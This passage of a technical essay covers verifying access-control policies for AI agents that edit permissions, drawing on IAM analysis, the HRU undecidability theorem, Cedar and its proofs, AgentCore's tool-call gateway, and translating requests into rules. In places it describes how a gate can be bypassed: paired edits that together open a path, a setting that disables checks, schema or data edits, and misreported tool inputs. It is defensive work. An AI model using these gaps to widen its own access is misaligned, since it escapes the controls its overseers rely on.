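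Polinsky and colleagues analysed 731 applications collected from GitHub in 2021. In 90% of them, every function shared one policy, and in about 30%, every function could reach every resource. They found 227 applications with a path through which a member of the public might cause a private resource to be read, and four in which the data could then move to a publicly readable place. They stress that such paths should be reviewed but may not be flaws. Nearly all the analyses took less than a second, which is fast enough to check a change before it takes effect, although most of the applications had five or fewer functions.

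Grasp assumes that the attacker can't change any policies, which doesn't hold for an agent whose job includes changing them. For such an agent, the graph also needs arrows for the right to edit a policy, as in the loop of three roles, and following one of those arrows can create new ones elsewhere.

### When no program can decide

When some permissions allow changes to others, a proof about current policies doesn't show what a principal could eventually obtain. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, proved that no program can determine this for every system.

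Their model is a table with a row for each subject (a user or program) and a column for each object (such as a file). Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. A fixed set of commands can change the table, for example:

```
confer_read(owner, friend, file):
    if owner has "own" over file
    then add "read" to friend's rights over file
```

A command tests whether certain rights are present and, if they are, adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. A right leaks if some sequence of commands can put it in a table cell that didn't already contain it. The theorem is that no program can determine, for every set of commands and every starting table, whether a given right can leak.

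The proof uses permissions to simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each square of the tape is represented by a subject, and each subject owns the next, which keeps the squares in order. The symbol on a square is represented by a right that its subject holds over itself. The machine's current state is another right, held by the subject for the square being read. Each step of the machine becomes a command that moves these rights, and a command creates a new subject when the machine needs more tape. The right that represents the final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. No program can predict for every Turing machine whether that will happen, so no program can predict every leak.

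Restricting the system can make the question decidable, but not every restriction helps:

| Restriction | Can a program always decide whether a right leaks? |
|---|---|
| Each command performs only one operation | Yes |
| No command creates subjects or objects | Yes, but it is PSPACE-complete |
| Commands never delete or destroy anything | No |
| The take-grant model | Yes, in time proportional to the system's size |

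Harrison and colleagues proved the first two results, and called the first class of systems too limited to be realistic. Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model* attributes the third result to later work by Harrison and Ruzzo. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found two errors in the 1976 paper. One was the assumption, in the analysis of single-operation commands, that deletions could be ignored. The main theorem still holds, and they proved that the question remains undecidable when it names a particular subject and object, as Acme's question about report-job and payroll would.

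Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented the take-grant model in the same year as the original theorem, and O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results* contrasts the two. The model has a small, fixed set of rules. A subject with the "take" right over another party can copy any right that party holds, and a subject with the "grant" right can give the other party any right the subject holds. If every party is a subject and all of them cooperate, one can obtain another's right whenever a chain of take and grant links joins them, whichever way the links point. A program can decide this quickly because it only has to check whether the two are connected.

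Taking on a role in AWS is much like "take", but editing another role's policy is more powerful than "grant". In the loop of three roles, R3 can give R1 administrator permissions as long as it has the right to attach policies, even if R3 doesn't have those permissions itself.

### What this means for an agent that edits permissions

The theorem hardly matters for an agent that can write any policy without a check, because such an agent can obviously give itself anything the organisation's own limits allow. The harder case is an agent whose edits are subject to conditions, because those conditions help determine what access a sequence of edits can produce.

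A gate can enforce a fixed rule, such as "no path leads from deployer to payroll", by rejecting every change that would break it. If the current policies satisfy the rule, later ones will too, so the gate doesn't have to predict the sequence of changes. It only has to check one set of policies at a time against the rule, which is a decidable problem.

That argument holds only if every change passes through the gate, including changes made by people and the detaching of a boundary. The rule must cover paths as well as individual requests, or the two edits to deployer will pass. The gate must also check edits in order, each against the latest state. If two agents submit changes at once and the gate compares both with the same old policies, each change can pass even though together they open the path.

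For writing such a rule, Harrison and colleagues suggested removing the owner and other trusted subjects before asking whether a right could spread. An owner can always give a right away, so a test that includes the owner will always report a possible leak. Acme could remove its human administrators in the same way, but should leave the agent in, because the test is meant to check the agent's actions. Acme could also stop the agent from creating roles. With a fixed set of roles and resources, even questions about long sequences of edits become decidable, though the general problem can still take far too long to solve.

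Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, reach similar results for agents themselves. They model an agent as a language model joined to a general-purpose computer, and prove that no algorithm can predict whether such an agent will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous program. With limits on memory and running time, the problem is decidable but PSPACE-complete. They also prove that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together, as Monday's and Tuesday's edits were. The first result doesn't apply to a gate on permissions, because the gate checks the proposed change and doesn't predict what the agent will do. But the gate can't stop the agent from misusing access it already has.

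### Properties that survive later additions

Checking every change takes effort, so it would be useful to know which properties later additions can't break. Gheorghiu (2026), in *Verification of Robust Properties for Access Control Policies*, calls a property robust if it holds no matter how people later extend the policy. The method is meant for incomplete policies, and Gheorghiu presents it as a complement to Zelkova and Margrave.

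One example is a conference that hasn't yet chosen its chair. Alice, Bob and Carol are candidates, and all three have submitted papers. The organisers want to be sure that whoever becomes chair can't review a particular paper. They can prove this for each candidate from the existing rules before the chair is chosen. If Dave becomes a fourth candidate, they need one more proof, and the first three remain valid.

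A new rule can reverse an ordinary refusal, so Gheorghiu uses a stronger kind of prohibition. A policy robustly forbids something if any extension that permitted it would make the policy permit everything, which would make it useless. This definition refers to infinitely many possible extensions. Gheorghiu proves that it can still be checked by searching for a proof in a small logic-programming language, but nobody has built a tool that does this yet.

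The method assumes that people only add rules and never withdraw them. AWS policies don't fit this well, because an added deny statement can remove access and an agent can delete statements. Still, an explicit deny in AWS overrides any allow, so if the bucket's policy denies payroll files to everyone except payroll-sync, no added allow statement can let report-job read them directly. Acme would only have to check that later edits keep the deny intact.

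Because the deny exempts payroll-sync, an agent that can pass that role to a function can still read payroll without changing the deny. Acme therefore also has to control who can pass payroll-sync, assume it or change its trust policy.

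## Cedar, a policy language designed to be analysed

AWS translated IAM's policy language into logic when customers were already relying on it. For Cedar, a newer open-source language, AWS designed the language and its translation into logic together. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) explains which features the designers included and which they gave up so that a solver could answer questions about any Cedar policy.

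Cedar is meant for the permissions inside a company's own applications. For example, a firm that runs a document-sharing site can write its rules about who may open which document in Cedar, and have the site check each action with Cedar's engine first. AWS uses Cedar in its services Amazon Verified Permissions and AWS Verified Access, according to the summary of *Cedar*, a talk by Hicks, one of the language's designers.

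### Report-job in Cedar

Every Cedar policy starts with permit or forbid. A request succeeds if at least one permit matches it and no forbid does, which is also how IAM treats allow and deny statements. Suppose Acme kept its files in a service of its own instead of S3. The policy for the nightly report would be:

```
permit (
  principal == Role::"report-job",
  action == Action::"readFile",
  resource in Folder::"reports"
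);
```

For the last condition, Cedar checks whether the file belongs to a folder, whereas IAM compares the file's name with a text pattern. Roles, files and folders are all entities. Each has a type and an identifier, and can also have parents and attributes, such as an owner. The test `in` is true if the folder is anywhere above the file in the hierarchy. Acme's service has to supply the entity data when it requests a decision.

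A schema lists the types of entity, their attributes and the actions that apply to them:

```
entity Role;
entity Folder in [Folder];
entity File in [Folder] { locked: Bool };
action readFile appliesTo { principal: [Role], resource: [File] };
```

Acme could now add a rule that nobody may read a locked file:

```
forbid (principal, action, resource)
when { resource.locked };
```

If the author misspells `locked`, the policy causes an error on every request, because files have no attribute with the misspelled name. Cedar ignores a policy that causes an error. Ignoring a permit can only make Cedar refuse requests it should allow, but ignoring this forbid would open every locked file to anyone with a matching permit. Cedar's validator, a type checker that compares policies with the schema, catches the misspelling before anyone uses the policy. Cedar itself doesn't require anyone to run the validator.

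The validator also deals with the missing keys that cause trouble in IAM. If the schema marks `locked` as optional, the validator rejects the rule above and accepts `resource has locked && resource.locked`. The author therefore has to check whether the attribute exists, but can still choose the wrong outcome for when it doesn't. The accepted version lets people read any file that has no `locked` attribute.

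### What the language leaves out

Cedar has no general loops, and a policy can search a set or the hierarchy only by testing whether something belongs to it. A policy author can permit access to members of a file's reviewer group, but can't write a condition that examines each reviewer in turn. AWS's *Limitations* adds that Cedar has no regular expressions or floating-point numbers. Patterns can use only the star wildcard, and decimals have at most four places after the point.

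Cedar's strict type system also doesn't allow one entity type to be a subtype of another, so the translation can represent each type separately in the formula.

An early version of Cedar could measure the length of a string. The team's formal model and its production code counted length differently, because one character on the screen can take several bytes. The developers decided the feature confused people more than it helped them, so they removed it.

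These restrictions rule out some policies that people may want. Rego, a popular alternative, lets policy writers define their own rules for combining evidence, but it builds on a logic language in which no program can always decide whether two sets of rules are equivalent. In tests by Cutler and colleagues, who designed Cedar, Cedar was 43 to 81 times faster than Rego at deciding requests. For checking permission changes, Cedar's ability to compare any two versions of a policy matters more than its speed.

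### How the compiler handles a hierarchy

Cedar's symbolic compiler turns policies into SMT formulas, as Zelkova does for IAM. The additional difficulty is the entity data, which the compiler doesn't have. It treats the data as unknown, and lets the solver choose the hierarchy as well as the request. If folders(x) stands for the set of all folders above x, the report-job policy becomes:

```
principal = Role "report-job"
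AND Folder "reports" is in folders(resource)
```

A solver with that much freedom could choose an impossible hierarchy. Suppose a policy requires team A to be in team B and team B to be in team A. Cedar doesn't allow such loops, so no request can satisfy the policy, but the solver might still report one that does. A constraint that no team is above itself would prevent this, but it would have to hold for every team, and statements about all entities make the problem undecidable and lead to timeouts.

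Cutler and colleagues state the constraints only for the entities that the policy can look at. For the two teams, with above(x) for the set of teams above x, they include:

```
A is not in above(A)
if B is in above(A), then everything in above(B) is in above(A)
```

The policy puts B in above(A) and A in above(B). The second constraint then requires A to be in above(A), which the first forbids. The solver correctly finds no solution, without having to check any other team.

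The solver's answer may still contain loops among entities that the policy doesn't use. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) added a step that removes these loops and produces a finite counterexample, made up of a request and its accompanying data. This makes the analysis complete as well as sound, because every violation it reports is real for some valid data. Torlak describes Zelkova as sound but not complete.

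### What the team proved and what it only tested

Cedar's developers wrote a model of the language in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) lists the properties they proved, including that a matching forbid always overrides a permit, that the order of policies never matters, and that a policy that passes the validator never causes a type error. Proving the last of these took 18 person-days, according to AWS. Work on the proofs exposed four bugs in the validator, including one that could make it run forever.

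In 2024 the proof that the symbolic compiler is correct existed only on paper. Torlak has since completed it in Lean, by splitting it into two steps:

```
compile with unknowns, then fill in the values
  = compile with the values already filled in
  = Cedar's own evaluation of the request
```

Once each equality has been proved, the main theorem can be proved in four lines. The supporting proofs for the whole framework are about 21,700 lines long and took 505 hours. Using these proofs, Torlak built and verified five analyses for an AWS service in one working day. They include tests of whether one policy set implies another and whether two policy sets are equivalent.

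AWS runs code written in Rust, which is better suited to production software, but nobody has proved that code correct. Disselkoen and colleagues instead generate millions of policies, requests and sets of data, and compare the Rust program's answers with the Lean model's. They test each component for six hours a day. By 2024, this comparison and related random tests had found 21 bugs. In one, the Rust program accepted network addresses written in base eight, but the model did not.

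| Part of Cedar | Why people can rely on it |
|---|---|
| Rules for evaluating policies | Lean model with proofs |
| Translation into formulas | Lean proof that it agrees with the model |
| SMT solver | Trusted without a proof |
| Production engine and translator in Rust | Random tests against the Lean versions |
| Parser, which reads the policy text | Random tests, with no Lean model |

Random testing missed some serious bugs. In one case, the Rust program implemented `in` incorrectly, and the generator never produced a case that exposed the error. Report-job's policy depends on that operator. The developers also found that about a third of the conditions in a typical run were just "true" or "false", so they wrote another generator that produces more varied ones.

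AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* therefore overstates the guarantee when it says that the proofs ensure results "exactly match how your policies will behave in production". *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026), which presents a way to generate verified C code for a narrower policy language, describes both approaches more accurately: "Neither approach eliminates trust; both relocate it." Even so, Cedar's translation into logic is backed by a proof, unlike IAM's.

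### How long an analysis takes

Cutler and colleagues timed the compiler on three example applications. They took policies that listed several actions, split each into one policy per action, and checked that access stayed the same. The median time to translate and solve ranged from 45 to 120 milliseconds.

They then broke the equivalence by editing only the schema, adding a new action to an existing group. Cedar lets one action belong to another, and `action in` covers the members of a group while `action ==` doesn't. The new action was therefore available under the original policies but not under the split ones. The solver found the difference in 55 to 134 milliseconds.

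The same feature lets an agent change access without editing a policy. If a policy permits `action in Action::"readFile"` and an agent moves `deleteFile` into that group, everyone the policy covers can then delete files. The comparison command that AWS shows takes two policy sets and a single schema, so it wouldn't detect this change. Acme would have to treat every schema edit as a permission change and review it separately.

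Torlak ran a later version on eight sample applications. Median times were under 20 milliseconds to write each formula and under 40 to solve it. The largest application had 15 policies, and checking all of them against each other took seven seconds. These figures suggest that the analysis is fast enough for a gate, but they don't show how well the compiler handles hundreds of policies or how long the slowest questions take.

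### Comparing policy sets and finding dead rules

Cedar Analysis is an open-source package from AWS that contains the symbolic compiler and a command-line tool. The tool compares two policy sets and gives one of four results for each combination of principal type, action and resource type: equivalent, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable.

In an example from AWS's introduction to the package, a photo-sharing site has one policy that lets people view their own photos and any image file that isn't private. A developer splits it into a permit for owners, a permit for image files and a forbid for private files. The tool reports that the new version, which looks equivalent, is less permissive because the forbid also stops owners from viewing their own private photos. Moving the exception for private files into the permit for image files makes the new version equivalent to the original.

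Acme would get a less helpful answer about the agent's broad repair, which in Cedar replaces `Folder::"reports"` with `Folder::"acme-data"`. At Acme, the first folder is inside the second, but the schema specifies only that folders can be inside folders. The solver can therefore choose data in which reports/ is somewhere else and report-job loses access to it. The result is "incomparable", although with Acme's real data the change only adds access.

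The same gap can block a good change. If Acme's ceiling allows everything in the folder regional/, a permit that names only eu.csv fails the check, because the solver also considers cases where eu.csv is in another folder. Acme would have to name the file in the ceiling as well, or write both policies as patterns that match file names, as in IAM.

The tool also looks for mistakes within one policy set. It reports permits that have no effect because another permit already covers them, permits with contradictory conditions, permits that a forbid cancels completely, and actions that nobody is allowed to take under the policies. Torlak's demonstration tool, which runs similar checks, found likely mistakes in three of eight sample applications published by Cedar's own developers.

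These findings are useful to an agent whose new permit doesn't fix an error, since they can show that a forbid is overriding the permit. The agent may then try to delete the forbid, so Acme needs the comparison too. *AutoCedar* (2026), a paper on having language models write Cedar policies, describes a compiler command that returns a concrete request when a comparison fails. AWS's check for IAM policies doesn't return one.

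### Deciding whether a tool call may run

AWS also uses Cedar to control agents directly. Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is part of AWS's platform for running agents, and became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). An agent's language model can't do anything by itself. It acts by calling tools, such as a program that issues refunds, and AgentCore can route these calls through a gateway. The gateway refuses every call unless a Cedar policy permits it. (At the start of December 2026 AWS previewed Greenlight, which adds further rule checks for agents, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026).)

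AWS's May 2026 post *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that a model's plan can't be trusted to enforce its own limits, because malicious text in the model's input can redirect it. The rules therefore belong outside the agent, in a language that people can read and a solver can analyse. According to the post, English is too ambiguous for this, and general-purpose languages such as Python are too hard to analyse.

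The gateway generates the schema from its list of tools, so each tool becomes an action. When the agent requests the list, the gateway leaves out any tools that the policies would always refuse, so that the model doesn't try to call them.

One of the post's examples shows how easily a person could misjudge an edit to such a policy. The policy permits bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items, unless they include limited-edition products. An edit adds a condition to this exception, so that the exception applies only to orders of more than 200 items. The new policy has more conditions, but it permits the discount on an order of 73 limited-edition items, which the old policy refused. Cedar Analysis reports the change as more permissive.

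When someone attaches a policy to a gateway, AgentCore analyses the whole policy set and rejects the new policy if it finds errors such as conflicts or redundant rules. Whoever adds the policy can turn this check off with a setting that AWS documents, `IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS`. A tutorial by the IT company Classmethod, *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, uses it to add a `forbid` policy. A separate mode only logs decisions and lets every call through. An agent that can edit policies shouldn't be able to change either setting.

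A solver can compare a policy only with something equally precise, which limits the post's promise of "mathematical certainty" that policies will behave as intended. In AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, an example is supposed to limit refunds to "$500 or less", but its policy requires the amount to be less than 500, so a refund of exactly $500 is denied. An analysis of the policy alone would not detect this error, because the policy contains no contradiction.

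### What Cedar can't settle

AWS doesn't use Cedar to decide IAM requests, so Acme can't attach the Cedar version of report-job's policy to its S3 bucket. Cutler and colleagues translated a sample of IAM policies into Cedar by hand and found it fairly straightforward, but they didn't build a general translator. Any translation would also have to be proved correct before Acme could be certain that a result about the Cedar version held for the IAM policy.

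AgentCore can still restrict which IAM policies an agent edits. Suppose Acme's gateway offers a tool that replaces a role's policy:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"IamTool__put_role_policy",
  resource
) when { context.input.roleName == "report-job" };
```

The agent can now edit report-job's policy and no other role's. But Cedar treats the new IAM policy as text in the tool call. It can match that text against wildcard patterns, but it can't work out which requests the policy would allow, so it would let through the broad repair as well as the narrow one. Acme still needs a tool like Zelkova to check what the new policy allows.

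Cedar also cannot check whether the facts in a request are true. In another of the post's discount policies, the customer's tier comes from a signed login token that the model can't alter, but the model fills in the quantity and the product types. If it reports 50 items when the customer ordered five, the policy permits the discount, and only the discount tool could detect the mistake.

Stored data matters just as much, because changing it can grant access while every policy stays the same. Anyone who can move a payroll file into reports/ can let report-job read it. Cutler and colleagues built a document-sharing example in two ways. In one, the application grants access by adding an entry to the data, which a policy comparison doesn't cover. In the other, it creates a new policy from a template, so the comparison includes the grant. The second design nearly doubled the time per decision in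 that example, but the original time was only about five millionths of a second. A company that wants to check every grant should probably accept the slower decisions.

Missing data can be worse, because it can make Cedar ignore a forbid. The proofs assume that the data includes every entity that the policies and the request mention. Suppose an analyst at Acme may read all files except locked ones, and the service fails to load the record of a locked file. Cedar can't look up the `locked` attribute, so the forbid causes an error, Cedar ignores it, and the analyst can read the file. The validator can't prevent this, because the policy is correct. With each decision, Cedar reports which policies caused errors, so Acme's service could refuse any request that produces an error.

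## Turning what people want into a rule that can be checked

Every check described so far compares a policy with something equally precise, such as an older policy or a ceiling. A specification is a precise statement of what a policy must or must not allow, and somebody has to write it. Most requests for access start as a sentence in an email or a ticket, which a solver can't use. After a burst of enthusiasm among programmers for AI formal verification, Wayne (2026) wrote in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, "To verify a property, we need to have a property to verify." Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, a post for the company Runtime Verification, argue that AI has made proofs so much easier to produce that writing the specification is now the bottleneck.

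### One request, three rules

Suppose the head of Acme's reporting team sends an agent the message "let the reporting team see regional data". The nightly job uses the role report-job, and the team's analysts use a role called report-analyst. The folder regional/ holds sales figures, including eu.csv. Acme also keeps a breakdown of salaries by region, in payroll/by-region/. The agent could turn the message into any of these rules:

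```
Job:     p = "report-job" AND a = "s3:GetObject"
         AND r begins with "acme-data/regional/"

Folder:  p = "report-analyst" AND a = "s3:GetObject"
         AND r begins with "acme-data/regional/"

Topic:   p = "report-analyst" AND a = "s3:GetObject"
         AND (r begins with "acme-data/regional/"
              OR r begins with "acme-data/payroll/by-region/")
```

Under Job, "the reporting team" means the program that produces the report. Under Folder it means the people, and "regional data" means whatever is in the folder of that name. Topic also lets the people in, but "regional data" now covers any figures that Acme breaks down by region. Three requests are enough to tell the rules apart:

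| Request | Job | Folder | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| report-job reads regional/eu.csv | Allowed | Denied | Denied |
| report-analyst reads regional/eu.csv | Denied | Allowed | Allowed |
| report-analyst reads payroll/by-region/eu.csv | Denied | Denied | Allowed |

Now suppose the agent settles on Topic, adds a matching statement to the bucket's policy, and Acme checks that statement against a ceiling that somebody also wrote with Topic in mind. The formula for the solver is then:

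```
Topic AND NOT Topic
```

No request can satisfy it, so the change passes and the analysts can read the salary files. Job and Folder pass in the same way when the ceiling is based on the same reading. General checks don't help either, because each rule allows at least one request, none contradicts itself and none grants public access.

The solver becomes useful when it has two different readings to compare. If the ceiling is Folder and the change is Topic, it finds the request for payroll/by-region/eu.csv. Acme learns from this that the rules differ, but not which one the head of reporting meant.

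The message is ambiguous in other ways too. "See" might include listing the names of the files. The message might also mean only that the team must have access to regional data, in which case a policy that lets the whole company read regional/ would satisfy it. If it means that only the team may have access, the policy must also keep everyone else out.

### Where a rule can come from

The rule that takes the least work is one that somebody else has already written. "Not public" means the same for every AWS customer, so nobody at Acme has to interpret it, and years of use have tested the definition. But all three of Acme's rules satisfy it. Built-in properties catch what nearly every company would call a mistake, and letting analysts read salaries isn't in that category.

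Acme's security staff could write a ceiling instead. They may know that payroll/by-region/ exists, which the agent can't tell from a folder called regional/. But writing the ceiling would take their time and everybody else's. CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), a Chinese trade report on AWS's new service for restricting agents, quotes two analysts on the difficulty. Shashi Bellamkonda of Infotech says that security, legal, communications and finance staff all have to agree on the rules. Finance can set a limit on refunds, but a person has to interpret an instruction to use good judgement with upset customers. Frank Dickson of Dickson Research says that most companies' policies are in folders, in the heads of a few long-serving employees, or in exceptions that nobody wrote down.

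A program can infer a rule from access logs, without any meetings, by allowing what people and programs have actually done. This works reasonably well for a job that has run the same way for a year. It doesn't help with the reporting team's request, because the analysts have never read regional/, so the rule would leave them out. It also turns old mistakes into rules. If the analysts had been opening salary files for months because of a careless grant, the new rule would let them continue.

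Program code can be a more exact source than logs. If the report program has a line that opens regional/eu.csv, a tool can work out that report-job needs to read that one file. AWS's IAM Policy Autopilot drafts policies from code this way. The resulting rule is narrow, but it is based on what the program does, which may differ from what it should do. If the program opened a payroll file by mistake, the rule would permit that too.

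### Rules drawn from a program and its documents

*Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest test of code as a source of rules. Its tool, also called Reparo, uses a language model to write an access policy from a project's code, comments and documentation. In one example, an online bookstore's documentation allows publishers to view their own books but doesn't define "own". The schema gives every book an owner, and a line of code sets the owner to the publisher's user name. The model has to combine the documentation, schema and code to write a rule that a machine can apply.

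Mostofa and colleagues collected 228 GitHub projects whose developers use Cedar, Rego or a third policy language, OpenFGA. They couldn't use the developers' own policies as an answer key, because 41% to 56% of those policies, depending on the language, failed the language's own validator. Instead, they had Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro write the policies, while GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2 read the same material and wrote test requests, each with the decision they expected.

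Almost all the policies were valid after automatic repair, but validity only means that a policy is well formed. The more interesting figure is how often a policy's decisions matched the expected ones:

| Language | Agreement with the tests |
|---|---|
| OpenFGA | 98.2–99.6% |
| Cedar | 82.0–86.5% |
| Rego | 76.3–80.2% |

The researchers reviewed 390 of the tests by hand and confirmed that between 91.5% and 96.9% were correct. One project took about five minutes and cost between $0.55 and $1.57.

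In a smaller trial on 12 Cedar projects, policies written from all the material agreed with the tests 91.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for policies written from code alone, 57.9% from documentation alone and 52.0% from comments alone. The comparison is a little unfair to the single sources because the tests came from all the material, so a policy written from code was bound to miss rules that appeared only in the documentation. Still, it shows that a tool that reads only code will miss much of what the developers wrote elsewhere.

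The validators could not catch a misread intention, because they have no access to what anyone intended. The tests could, provided the two models interpreted the material differently. Mostofa and colleagues warn that errors in the policy and the tests may be correlated, because both come from the same evidence. Two design choices add to that risk. When a policy and a test disagree, the test-writing model first reconsiders its own test, so the tests are not fully independent of the policy they check. When the sources conflict, the policy-writing model is instructed to follow the code, so if a developer forgot an access check that the documentation calls for, those instructions would lead the model to omit it from the policy too.

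### Rules translated from English

Language models have become much better at writing policies. *AutoCedar* reports the results of a 2025 study by Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, in which models had to reconstruct existing policies. Reasoning models produced an equivalent policy 93.7% of the time, and other models 45.8%. Comparing each model's policy with the existing one could expose every misreading, but a company writing a rule for the first time has no existing policy to compare against.

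The AutoCedar tool is meant to make up for this by splitting the translation into pieces small enough to review. Its running example is a musician who shares an album through a web app. One requirement is that "the producer may also download any track". This could let the producer download tracks without being in the band, or it could limit downloads to a band member who is also the producer. The model has to record which reading it chose, and a reviewer, who may be a person or another model, accepts or rejects it. If the requirements don't state whether a list of permitted cases is complete, the tool also prompts the reviewer to say whether it is.

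The model then writes a short formula for each sentence, and the reviewer sees the formula in plain English next to the original sentence. A program combines the approved formulas into floors and ceilings. The model writes the actual policy only after this step, and the solver compares the policy with the floors and ceilings. If the comparison fails, the model receives feedback on whether to tighten or loosen the policy, and tries again.

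In one experiment, the researchers supplied the floors and ceilings for 221 tasks, so each model only had to find a policy that satisfied them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both succeeded on all 221, for less than five cents a task on average, so finding a policy that meets a precise rule is evidently no longer the hard part.

In a second experiment, AutoCedar produced the floors and ceilings itself. The researchers assembled 200 structured specifications and compiled each into a reference policy with an ordinary program. A language model then rewrote each specification as English prose. AutoCedar's policy allowed exactly the same requests as the reference in 178 cases (89%). The same model, GPT-6-Luna, matched the reference in 132 cases (66%) when it wrote the policies directly.

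AutoCedar finished 197 of the 200 policies, and the solver confirmed that every one of them met its floors and ceilings. Nineteen were still wrong because their floors or ceilings were wrong. In 17 of the 19, a floor required access that the reference policy denied, so about one in twelve of the finished policies granted access they should have refused, despite a valid proof. The solver could not detect these errors, and only comparison with the reference policies revealed them.

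Real requirements are probably harder, since the prose in this test came from structured specifications and was clearer than most. The researchers also tried three real sets of requirements, for course registration, conference management and health records. The correct answers came from other researchers' annotations, which the AutoCedar team turned into 316 requests by hand. AutoCedar's schema could express 270 of these requests, and its policy decided 268 of them correctly. With direct generation, the schema could express 253 and the policy decided 109 correctly. In a separate study, 14 people compared excerpts without knowing which method had produced them, and chose AutoCedar's in 82 of 98 answers. The method depends on human reviewers to catch misreadings, but the researchers have not yet tested how well people do this.

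In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) translate an agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and a written policy into Cedar rules for the agent's tool calls. Gemini 3 Pro writes the rules. Cedar's own tools reject those with errors or contradictions, and a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judges whether the rest match the original text.

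Mondl and colleagues tested the rules on recorded runs of agents working with medical records. The rules were based on an 88-rule safety policy that other researchers had drafted with GPT-5.2. Those researchers had coded 23 of the 88 rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.7 copy further restrictions from the code of the medical-records server. The combined rules blocked between 94% and 100% of the runs in which an agent tried to write to a record, including runs on ordinary tasks where nobody was trying to manipulate the agent.

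Mondl and colleagues attribute the high rates to covering more of the policy than the hand-coded version did. They may be right, since the two rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before writing, and an agent that skips those steps has broken the policy. But nobody had marked which runs the rules should block, and a rule that forbade all writing would have scored 100%. Cedar's tools could not determine whether the rules blocked the right runs, and the only check on the rules' meaning was another language model's assessment.

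### Platzer's objection

In *AWS Greenlight Uses Formal Logic to Constrain AI Agents* (IEEE Spectrum, December 2026), the computer scientist André Platzer objected that one can never be sure of having translated English into logic correctly. This objection applies to Greenlight because customers write rules for their agents in plain language (Millward, 2026, *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*). The service can look for gaps and conflicts among those rules, but a misread rule may not conflict with anything. Dickson similarly writes in CBINEWS that mathematics can prove that a rulebook is consistent, but not that it is the right one.

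A better solver would not remove the problem. To prove that Folder correctly translates "let the reporting team see regional data", a solver would have to compare Folder with a formula for what the sentence means. Somebody would have to write that formula from the sentence, and could misread the sentence in the same way.

A version of this problem arises when AI systems translate written proofs into Lean, because a Lean proof can be valid without confirming the written argument. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text, which a faithful translation requires, is harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a question that no program can always answer. One of its practical examples is OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to the paper,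 the Lean version does not correspond to the written proof.

Their theoretical result is less worrying for Acme because it concerns mathematical text in general, whereas a request for access usually involves a few roles, actions and folders. Acme can also ask the head of reporting what the message meant, which a program working from the text alone can't do. Platzer is still right that certainty is out of reach, but AutoCedar's 19 wrong policies are enough practical evidence of that without the halting problem.

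### Catching a misreading early

People are often better at judging examples than formulas. Acme could have a model write several readings of the message and the solver find requests on which those readings differ. The head of reporting would then see the three requests from the table above, in plain words, and say yes or no to each.

Suppose the head of reporting answers that the job should read eu.csv, the analysts should read it too, and nobody on the team should read salaries by region. No column in the table has that pattern, so all three rules were wrong. The right rule is Job OR Folder. The head of reporting has corrected the rule without reading any logic, and may not have noticed until then that the message was ambiguous.

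Each answer rules out at least one reading, so ten readings need at most nine questions to get down to one. But the questions can miss a mistake that all the readings share. If every reading had included payroll/by-region/, the solver would have found no disagreement about it, and no question would have mentioned salaries. It would be sensible to add a few questions about sensitive files even when the readings agree on them, though too many would lead reviewers to approve by reflex again.

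A second translation can reveal a misreading without taking up anyone's time. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) have a model translate a rule into logic, then back into English, then into logic again. A solver compares the two formulas. If they differ, a model tries to work out which step went wrong, and another model call repairs that step.

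The tests covered 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the Texas Parks and Wildlife Code, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. There was no answer key, so a separate, smaller language model estimated how far the English had drifted from the original rule. Its estimates showed 1.4 to 2.5 times more drift in the rules that failed the comparison than in those that passed. When Claude diagnosed the fault, repairing only the faulty step worked best. GPT-5.2's diagnoses were unreliable, but replacing them with Claude's restored the advantage of this approach, even when GPT-5.2 did the rest of the work.

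Amrollahi and colleagues call agreement necessary but not sufficient, and Acme's message shows why. A model might translate the message as Job, describe that formula as "the role report-job may read files in regional/", and turn the description back into the same formula. The two formulas match, but the analysts still have no access, because the model misread the message in the first step and the later steps preserved the mistake.

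A more independent check would have a different model, or a person, translate the original message without seeing the first translation. If each translator misread one message in ten and their mistakes were independent, both would misread the same message about one time in a hundred. The real rate is probably higher, because an ambiguous phrase tends to mislead different readers in the same way, so two matching translations can still both be wrong. Disagreement between the translations is a good reason to ask a person.

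Acme can also avoid translating the same phrase again and again. It could define its common terms once, and have the security staff approve them:

```
reportingTeam(p):  p = "report-job" OR p = "report-analyst"
regionalData(r):   r begins with "acme-data/regional/"
```

The message then becomes a short combination of approved parts:

```
reportingTeam(p) AND a = "s3:GetObject" AND regionalData(r)
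```

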